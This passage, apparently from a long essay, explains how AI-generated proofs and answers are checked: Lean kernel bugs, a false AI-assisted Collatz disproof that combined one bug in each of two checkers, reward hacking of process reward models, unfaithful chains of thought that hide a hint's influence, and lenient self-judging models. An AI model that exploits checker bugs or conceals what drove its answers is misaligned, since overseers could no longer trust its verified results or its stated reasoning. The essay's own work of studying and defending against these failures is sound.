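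In practice, a translator can hide such a gap. Lean has a function, `sInf`, that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. If the translation uses `sInf`, the meaningless r for x₁ + x₂ − n becomes 1, and Lean accepts the remark. If it uses `Nat.find` instead, it would fail to compile, because `Nat.find` requires a proof that the set has a member. A reviewer who knows about such default values can look for them.

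Reviewers can do this for one theorem, but the task grows with the amount of text. In spring 2026 a group at Meta announced that AI had translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who were much less impressed. The project reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reader who went through them could not find one without a fatal error. The project had tested whether its translations were faithful mainly by having other AI models judge them.

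### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Answering Buzzard's second question can require special hardware, even though the question sounds trivial. When Anthropic asked him to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he would not make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had already put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary commands, including ones that delete files.

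A proof that compiles now may not compile under a newer version of Lean. This had happened to two of the 26 files behind the website. Both proofs were still correct, but a reader who followed the instructions would have seen errors. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions named the version of Lean to use.

The third question is whether the compiled code proves the headline theorem. Lean lets an author fill a gap with the word `sorry`, which invokes an axiom that, according to Lean's documentation, "can be used to prove anything". An author can also add new axioms, and a false or contradictory axiom makes every proof that depends on it worthless. Lean records which axioms each theorem uses, and a reader can print the list. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard axioms.

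A proof that uses only accepted axioms can still prove the wrong theorem, since the submitted code might redefine a familiar symbol. The program comparator catches this by checking the code against a statement of the theorem that the reader keeps in a separate, trusted file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed.

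### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

All these checks depend on the kernel. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in his essay for Proofs and Prompts that he believes theorems Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". The authority is the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a verification result to be reliable. It includes the kernel's logic and its code.

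The logic is the less worrying of the two. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the logic would therefore also be a contradiction in this extended set theory, which mathematicians have studied for decades.

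The checker's code may still contain errors. The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule for positive whole numbers in which an even number is halved and an odd number is multiplied by three and increased by one. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry` and passed both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

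The proof was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had omitted a type check on one part of certain nested data types. Lean's ordinary front end makes this check, so an honest author would not have run into the bug. nanoda also made the check, but a separate bug meant it did not verify a type's name in another kind of expression. The proof was built to put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official kernel did not check.

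Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before, but Kumar's project had used a slightly older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator gave no protection because it relied on the same kernel.

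De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, since the false proof needed a different bug in each. A second checker is a strong defence against accidental errors. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, independently of each other, both would accept only one in a trillion. That calculation doesn't apply to an AI system that searches for bugs, because it can look for one usable bug in each checker and combine them. Checkers can also share a bug. The checker lean4lean shared one with the official kernel, because its developers had modelled that part of it on the kernel.

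Such searches have become easy. Six days before releasing the fix for the Collatz bug, Lean's developers released a fix for another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). OpenAI then lent the developers an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found more mistakes in the kernel. Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. It would be unwise to rely on that continuing, because a loop of generating and checking rewards any proof the checker accepts, including one that exploits a bug.

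### Should a proof assistant store its proofs?

The Collatz episode revived an old argument about how to build proof assistants. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) contrasts two designs. Lean follows the de Bruijn criterion, under which the system writes out every proof as a complete object that a small separate program can check. In the LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, "theorem" is a protected data type. Only a few trusted functions can create a theorem, and each carries out one rule of logic. Every step is therefore valid when the program performs it, so the system can discard the details.

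Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, prefers the second design. Storing proofs takes a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares using an independent checker to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, the main kernel accepted a false proof and the independent checker also failed to catch it.

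Paulson's second objection is to the size of the kernel. Systems like Lean build recursive functions and complicated data types into the kernel, and several known bugs came from that code. In Isabelle and its relatives, programmers derive the same features from a few simple axioms. This is tedious, but a mistake in a derivation cannot introduce a contradiction, because the kernel checks the derivation. For users who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with its own correctness proof.

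De Moura defends stored proofs because they separate the checker from the code that produced the proof. When some people suggested restricting the Lean features that Kumar's proof used, he replied that an attacker could bypass any such restriction by writing the proof file directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel must be able to reject a bad proof by itself, in its own process, so it needs the whole proof as data.

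Paulson published his criticism on 30 July, and on 1 August de Moura reported that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of the additional kernel bugs that OpenAI's system had found. The bugs came from a deliberate search, not from false proofs that people had believed, but the result shows that the second checker would have helped. Storing proofs from an untrusted AI system also lets anyone recheck them later with a better checker that did not exist when they were written. Paulson's objection to large kernels is harder to answer, and Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic and working on smaller kernels.

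### Checkers that have their own proofs

Breitner first responded to the bugs with a certifying checker. For every step, it produced a justification in a simpler system based on set theory. By the end of the summer it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

He then set out to prove a checker correct. Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and its proof in Lean under his close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) states that the proof establishes that if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, that collection has a model in set theory. A collection that included a proof of "False" could have no model, so con-leche would never accept one. The checker gets through all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight parallel threads, and it executes about 30% fewer instructions than the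 official kernel. In November, people who wanted to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis turned to con-leche.

con-leche still depends on three assumptions. The first is that the set theory behind the model is consistent. The second is that the official kernel was right to accept con-leche's correctness proof, which is slightly circular, since doubts about that kernel were the reason for building con-leche. A kernel bug would do harm here only if the correctness proof happened to depend on it. The third is that Lean's compiler and runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses, execute con-leche as written.

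A second checker, con-ron, deals with the third assumption. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. con-ron relies on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's, and on Aeneas having represented the Rust code correctly. For compiler or runtime errors to let a false proof past both checkers, Lean and Rust would each need a suitable error. Both checkers still depend on the assumption about set theory and on the official kernel.

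Since version 4.35, Lean has included both checkers along with nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs all of them. De Moura warns that this does not scale to the largest projects. One recent project has more than 50 million lines, and external checkers cannot yet recheck only the changed part of a project.

### Errors in the surrounding software

A correct kernel does not help if the user sees the wrong verdict. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marked with the blue ticks of a checked theorem. Lean's official documentation treats those ticks as sufficient for everyday work. The cause was a bug in Lean's runtime that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

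When the verified object is a program, the surroundings include everything the program needs to run. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. This would also be true of a "compressor" that left the data unchanged, so the theorem alone does not show that the output is small or that other programs can read it.

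Gopinathan tested lean-zip in April 2026, three months before the Collatz bug, and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on seeing that the code was verified, then had it look for faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours (105,823,818 executions) and wrote 48 attack files. It found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but did find two other bugs.

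One bug was in the Lean runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory without checking that the sum fit in 64 bits. If n was close to the maximum, the sum wrapped round to a small number such as 23, and the program could then write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. The bug affected every version of Lean at the time, and therefore any Lean program that let an outsider choose the size of such an array.

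The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading the headers of ZIP archives. The agents had proved no theorems about this code. The header of a 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, whereas the standard unzip program first checks the listed size against the size of the file.

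Both bugs were outside the proofs. Gopinathan compares the result with a 2011 study of the C compiler CompCert, in which random testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. The absence of memory faults in lean-zip is weaker evidence for the value of its theorems. The unverified archive reader had none of its own either, probably because Lean itself prevents most of them. The theorems also rule out data changing when lean-zip compresses and then decompresses it, which Lean alone does not.

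### What to check before relying on a proof

Someone who wants to act on a machine-checked result can work through the following checks. The first three need human judgement, and software can do most of the rest.

- Read the formal statement and every definition it uses that does not come from a reviewed library. Look for zeros, default values and assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Trying the definitions on a few small examples catches many mistakes.
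- Compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper or announcement. The code may prove only a corollary. Treat the written argument as unchecked unless someone has compared it with the formal proof.
- If the theorem is about a program, find out what connects the formal model to the code that will run. A model that an AI system wrote after reading the code needs at least extensive testing against the real program.
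- Compile the code in a sandbox, with the version of Lean that the authors used.
- Print the axioms of the headline theorem itself. Artificial Wasteland notes that Lean's command for running all the checkers lists the axioms of everything it has examined, so its output cannot show what one theorem depends on.
- Run comparator with a statement from a source other than the generator.
- Recheck the proof with current versions of several independent kernels, including at least one that has its own correctness proof.
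- List what the theorem leaves out, such as the runtime, the compiler, the hardware and any code without a theorem, and test those parts by other means.

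## Do checkable intermediate steps make an informal answer reliable?

Most answers from language models come without a formal proof. Many do come with written reasoning, a "chain of thought", that a person or a program can check step by step. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that the whole argument is right is only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Now add a checker that catches nine in ten of the wrong steps, and suppose the model redoes those steps correctly. Each step then stays wrong only 0.1% of the time, and the chance rises to

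0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, but real mistakes cluster. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded every step of 200 solutions that three leading models wrote to recent competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. If its steps had been independent, even fewer would have been, since a ten-step solution with a 55% chance of getting each step right is fully right about once in 400 attempts. The graders counted any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a single mistake could make all the later steps count as wrong too.

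The 90% figure is more robust, because as a lower limit it does not require the mistakes to be independent. On average, 100 steps contain 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 uncaught mistakes, so at most one argument in ten can contain any. But the figure assumes that the checker catches nine in ten of the mistakes this model makes on this kind of problem, and that the model then corrects them. The model that Pipis and colleagues observed kept getting the rule for divisibility by 11 wrong, so it would not have met the second condition.

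### Why plausible steps can add up to a bad argument

Formal steps compose. If B follows from A and C follows from B, then C follows from A, and the same is true of a chain of a million steps. Lean's kernel can therefore check an enormous proof one inference at a time. In ordinary language, a word can change its meaning along the way:

1. An autopilot that never issues a wrong command is safe.
2. An autopilot that issues no commands never issues a wrong one.
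3. So an autopilot that issues no commands is safe.
4. Passengers can rely on a safe autopilot.

A checker that reads one line at a time could pass all four without noticing that the first uses "safe" in Lamport's narrow sense, meaning that nothing wrong happens, while the last uses it in the everyday sense. In a formal language, "safe" would have one definition, and the last line would need a proof from that definition, but no such proof exists.

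Hidden premises also make informal answers unreliable. The argument "The quantity falls at every pass, so the loop must end" resembles Floyd's, but it omits the premise that the quantity is a whole number that cannot go below zero. Without that premise, the quantity could fall forever, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on.

A checker of informal steps therefore has to look for what the text leaves out. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs a model acting as grader to reject a proof that leaves a key claim unjustified, misses a case, applies a theorem without verifying its hypotheses, or proves something other than what was asked. Each of these criteria requires the grader to judge how much a reader may fill in, which a proof assistant never has to do.

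### How a model learns to grade steps

Developers can train a model to make such judgements. In outcome supervision, the training signal is whether the final answer is right. In process supervision, every step gets its own label. A model trained on step labels is a process reward model. Given a question q and the steps x₁, …, xₜ, it outputs

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ),

its estimate of the probability that step t is right, as *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it. In the simplest version, training adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty of −log pₜ on steps labelled right and −log(1 − pₜ) on steps labelled wrong. Giving a wrong step a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, while giving a right step the same probability costs only 0.1.

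A developer can use the reward model to score several sampled solutions to a problem and keep the best one. One common score is the product of the step probabilities. A solution with probabilities 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.95 scores 0.27, and one with 0.90 at all four steps scores 0.66, so the developer keeps the second. The product would be the chance that every step is right if the probabilities were accurate and each were conditional on the earlier steps being right. The reward model can also guide a search by scoring several candidates for the next step before the generator continues.

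In the classic experiment, Lightman and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) trained otherwise identical reward models on the same solutions to mathematics problems, with labels either for each step or for the whole solution. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain at about 8%. Labels based only on the final answer reward bad reasoning when it reaches the right answer.

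People labelled about 800,000 steps for Lightman and colleagues' main data set, and such labelling is expensive. A cheaper method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model continue several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the known final answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75. The label estimates how often the model succeeds from that step, which is different from whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a high label if the model usually corrects the error later, and a correct step in a hard problem can get a low one. Pandit and colleagues also object that such a score shows only whether a step could lead to a correct answer.

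### Finding the first wrong step

Once an argument contains an error, it is unclear what it means for a later step to be right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels the whole text up to each step as right or wrong. Any text that includes the first error is labeled wrong, so grading the steps amounts to finding the first wrong one.

ProcessBench, a widely used test, gives a checker solutions to mathematics problems and asks for the first wrong step, or a statement that there is none. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker finds the right step, and b the share of correct solutions that it passes, the score is the harmonic mean

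2ab / (a + b).

A checker that passes everything has b = 1 but a = 0, and scores 0.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares many checkers on this test. Math-Shepherd, an early 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels, scored 31.5 out of 100. Another model of the same size, trained on human labels from Lightman and colleagues, scored 56.5. The two started from different language models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that a model trained on automatic pseudo-labels did very badly at locating errors.

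Zhang and colleagues' own model, which writes an analysis before each verdict and has access to the later steps as well as the earlier ones, scored 75.8. Without the later steps, a checker located the first error in 49.2% of cases and pointed to the wrong step in 37.6%. Giving it the later steps reduced the rate of wrong locations to 15.7%. Many of the false alarms had come from detours, in which the generator tried an idea that looked wrong but that it used later. o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 with no special training as a grader, scored 87.9, higher than all of these.

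These scores drop sharply on harder mathematics. The best process reward model in Pandit and colleagues' study scored 37.3 on their solutions, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. About four in five of their problems are open-ended, so a checker cannot just compare the final answer with a memorized one. GPT-5, the best of 29 checkers, scored 69.7. Weak checkers passed nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 49.4% over flawed and correct solutions, but the harmonic mean of its accuracies on the two groups was only 2.5%. These figures imply that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

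A checker that has to accept or reject an answer only needs to decide whether the solution contains an error, which is easier than identifying the first one. GPT-5 scored 89.5 on this easier task, but its two reported averages imply that it passed at least 6% of the flawed solutions. Much stronger models have appeared since that test and probably miss fewer errors, but a better score would not guarantee that they catch every error. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is itself a learned model that a generator can learn to exploit, and proposes replacing it with programmed checks wherever a step allows one.

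### Translating the steps for a solver

Some intermediate steps can be checked. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, PLDI, 2026) presents LORIS, a system that has a model propose loop invariants for C programs and then uses a solver to check the model's explanation of why they work.

In their example, a variable a starts at 0 and a counter j runs from 1 to m. Each pass adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it, and the task is to prove that −m ≤ a ≤ m at the end. GPT-4o proposed the invariants

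−(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1 and j ≥ 1.

Both invariants are true, but they are too weak for Frama-C, a verification tool for C, to derive the result from them. When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it proposed −m ≤ a ≤ m. This fails because nothing in it stops a from going from m to m + 1.

LORIS instead asks the model for a proof in ordinary language. The model wrote that j > m when the loop ends, and then substituted j = m + 1. A second session of the model translated this step into a logical implication:

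j > m ⇒ j = m + 1.

The solver rejected it because j could be 5 when m = 3. LORIS passed this error back to the model, which added the missing invariant j ≤ m + 1, a premise the proof had relied on without stating. Together with j > m, that forces j = m + 1, and Frama-C accepted the proof.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs. It succeeded in 93.1% of all runs, compared with about 85% for two rival systems that give the model counterexamples instead of feedback on its reasoning. In 41.2% of the successful runs, the model's first proposal failed and it needed that feedback. Each success cost about four cents on average, though LORIS used several times as many tokens as the cheapest rival.

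The result is reliable only because Frama-C checks the final invariants against the program. The step checks only guide the next guess. They could not replace Frama-C, because LORIS does not check whether the cases in a proof cover every possibility, and the translation of the steps is unreliable. When the researchers inspected 108 translated steps from ten runs, 90 were correct, and only two runs had every step translated correctly.

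Checking steps one at a time can also miss a mistaken view of the whole problem. In one program that LORIS failed to solve, a branch changes the sign of a variable y, but the branch never runs because its entry conditions contradict each other. The model's argument included the false assumption that y could become negative. The feedback helped to repair details of the argument about negative values but never led to a correction of that assumption.

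### Did the written steps produce the answer?

People often assume that a model's reasoning shows how it reached its answer, and researchers call the reasoning faithful if it does. Reasoning can be logically valid without being faithful, and several experiments have tested for faithfulness by altering the question, the reasoning text or the network.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. One claimed that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the option it pointed to, which happened 10,276 times. He then had another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

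The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Models admitted to using a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but to following their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so someone who sees only the final answer would usually not learn that a hint had played a part.

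The exact percentages deserve little weight. A second method of judging the same responses gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 design he followed, had reported 39% for that model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young suggests the DeepSeek-R1 results differ because his hints were more explicit, the judges used different criteria, and the model may have changed. The type of hint also matters a great deal. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and helpful hints in less than 2%.

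Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and made it answer at once. They kept only cases in which the reasoning had helped. Typically, a single sentence took the model from no clear answer to its final one, and on average that sentence came near the middle of the reasoning. One model, Gemma 4, often settled on its answer after 13–23% of its reasoning. Much of the later text sounded like hesitation and rechecking but didn't change the answer.

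They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when a fifth of the numbers before the turning point were changed, and in 95% when a fifth of those after it were changed. The early steps therefore affected the answer, while a line such as "let me verify this" was weak evidence that any verification had affected it.

Editing the text has a drawback as a test, because the model rereads the edited version and may follow it even if it reached its original answer another way. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, changed the network's internal values instead. Their tasks were chains of two to six lookups among invented names. They inserted the values from a run with a different intermediate name at the point where the model wrote that name, then checked whether the final answer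 changed to the one the new name implied.

In Qwen3-4B it did so 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the same values were inserted at a random place. Replacing the underlying fact in the question gave 83%, so 76.9% is close to the highest rate this method could give. The ordinary text-editing test gave 88.2% on the same tasks. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, so its written steps mattered least on the longest problems. Results from two small models on an artificial task are weak evidence about today's largest systems, but the comparison suggests that text editing overstates faithfulness.

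### When faithfulness matters and when it doesn't

A derivation that can be checked on its own does not need to be faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, the equation 252 × (−2) + 105 × 5 = 21 is just as good a certificate if the model recalled 21 first and found the equation afterwards.

The same reasoning applies to Young's hints. The hinted options were wrong, barring errors in the answer key, so any complete derivation of one must contain a false or unsupported step. A checker that finds this step can reject the derivation even if the model never mentions the professor. But many of the questions came from fields such as medicine, where a derivation depends on facts and judgements that no available checker can test.

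When the checker cannot test everything, readers tend to treat the derivation as evidence about the model. They may infer that the model understood the problem, ignored irrelevant cues, or will handle the next case in the same way. An unfaithful derivation supports none of these inferences, even if every step is true. For example, a model could choose the right answer because a professor endorsed it, give a valid argument for that answer, and then choose a wrong answer to the next question because the professor endorsed that one too.

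*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests treating a model's written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps it with long tasks, rather than as an account of how it thinks. It argues that most safety analyses may not need the reasoning to be completely faithful. If a model can't do a task without the scratchpad, the scratchpad has to contain some of the work, so it can be informative even if it leaves things out.

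### Models trained to convince a checker

Developers can also train the generator to produce evidence that a particular checker will accept. Prover–verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, train two networks together. The prover learns to convince the verifier, and the verifier learns to tell right claims from wrong ones. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They trained some provers to write correct solutions and others to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier. The verifier therefore had to learn to resist misleading arguments. They aimed to make the correct solutions easier for people to check.

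*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers study when the equilibria of these games correspond to valid proof systems. At an equilibrium, neither network could do better by changing only its own behaviour. But training may not end at an equilibrium, and a future model could find an argument that none of the provers used in training tried. Success in training therefore does not prove that the verifier is sound.

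The self-proving models of Amit and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the checker fixed and training only the generator. A person writes the checker and proves it sound, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. A model is β-self-proving if, for an input drawn from a given distribution, the checker accepts its answer with probability at least β.

Such a model is right on at least a share β − s of inputs, because accepted answers make up at least β of all cases and wrong accepted answers make up at most s. If s = 0, every accepted answer is right. Otherwise, at most a share s/β of the accepted answers is wrong, so if the checker rarely accepts the model's answers, s must be very small for the accepted ones to be reliable.

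The limit s holds for every input and every prover, but β is an average over one distribution of inputs. A high β therefore does not guarantee that the model can prove its answer to a particular question, and β may fall if users start asking different questions.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters. The certificate was the pair of multipliers in an equation like the one for 252 and 105, so s was 0. They trained the model on records of accepted proofs. In one version they then added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own accepted attempts, and in another they included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm in the records:

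| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Records of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Records, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Records with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model gave the right answer almost every time but could prove it in only three cases out of five. A user who insists on a proof would have to discard the other right answers or ask again. Reinforcement learning slowly narrowed the gap, but it cannot improve a model whose attempts the checker never accepts, because the parameters change only after an accepted attempt.

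The intermediate steps helped most, even though the checker never saw them because a small program removed them and passed on only the answer and the two multipliers. The models also proved answers for pairs of numbers that need more steps of Euclid's algorithm than the training records contained, so they had learned more than how to copy out those steps. However, with this method each new task needs its own sound checker and, so far, its own trained model.

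## How far can an answer be trusted when the checker makes mistakes?

For most outputs, the only available checker is a set of tests, a second language model acting as judge, or a person with limited time. All of these sometimes accept a wrong answer, so the reliability of an accepted answer depends on both the generator and the checker.

Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Answers that are right and accepted make up pt of the total, and answers that are wrong and accepted make up (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

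pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Take a checker that accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones, and give it 100,000 answers:

| Generator's accuracy p | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 999 | 9% |

In the last row, ten in eleven accepted answers are wrong even though the checker catches 99% of errors.

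Dividing pt by (1 − p)f gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

p/(1 − p) × t/f.

When the checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct increase by a factor of t/f, where t is the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer and f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. This ratio is 100 here. Making the checker stricter or more lenient makes accepted answers more reliable only if it raises the ratio.

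### Sampling until something passes

If p is low, it's tempting to keep generating until the checker accepts something. But when the attempts at a question are independent, an answer accepted on the thousandth attempt is exactly as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that N attempts yield a right answer when the program picks at random among the accepted ones. With s = pt + (1 − p)f, the chance that the checker accepts a single attempt, it is

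(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the accepted-answer formula, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as N grows. With p and f both 1% and t = 1, a single attempt gives a right answer 1% of the time, a wrong one 1% of the time, and no answer the rest of the time. A hundred attempts give a right answer 43.5% of the time and a wrong one 43.1% of the time, so the extra attempts replace "no answer" with right and wrong answers about equally often.

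If the generator can't solve a question, every answer it produces is wrong (p = 0). A loop with a sound checker rejects them all, so it runs forever or gives up at its limit. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers and the loop has no limit, the loop stops on a wrong answer with probability 1.

Hard questions also lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose that p is 0.5 on 90% of questions and 0.001 on the rest, with the same checker. After one attempt at each question, 98.8% of the accepted answers are right. If the program keeps trying until every question has an accepted answer, only 90% are right, because the easy questions soon have theirs and almost all the later ones are for hard questions. Among answers that took more than 20 attempts, about 9% are right.

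Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programs written by the models of the time. They used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, as the checker, and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were right. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program converted every number to an integer, which passed because the original tests contained only integers. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

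They also considered penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and no answer scores 0. Returning an answer then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c = 4. With that penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they plotted, even if computing was free. When the penalty was large enough, it was best to make no attempts at all.

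### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Today's models have a much higher p on such tasks, but f can be higher too. In Iyengar's study of 17 models on HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This may be because a strong model's remaining mistakes concern rare cases, which a short list of tests tends to omit.

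This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have more errors among their accepted programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. Most of the strong model's reliability comes from the model itself, since passing the tests multiplies the odds that its program is correct by only about three.

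The same thing happens when language models do the checking. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three fixed judge models grade the code changes that AI agents proposed for 250 real software issues, and compared their verdicts with the projects' test results. As the agents became more capable, the judges accepted more of the changes that failed the tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) concludes from its work on coding agents that checking has become harder than generating, and that a checker has to improve along with the generator.

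### Models that judge their own answers

A developer who has no tests can ask a model whether an answer is right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. The gain is the accepted-answer formula minus p, which is the improvement from resampling without limit. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different model family. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself and from other models in its family. One possible explanation is that strong models already check their work before answering, which leaves less for a second check to find. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

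Newer studies find the same leniency. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Every model was also more lenient towards its own errors than towards those of the other five, even though the answers did not show which model had written them. The odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the model's own. If a model accepts half of the comparable errors of others, those ratios mean that it accepts between 70% and 89% of its own.

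Hiding the proposed answer did not solve the problem, because models that reworked the question without seeing their earlier wrong answer still gave the same or a compatible one 79% of the time. Medical images are difficult for small open models, so the 71% figure doesn't show what a leading model would do on arithmetic. But even a strong judge with the answer key makes mistakes. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 graded 997 solutions to mathematics problems against reference answers and wrongly accepted about 4% of all the solutions.

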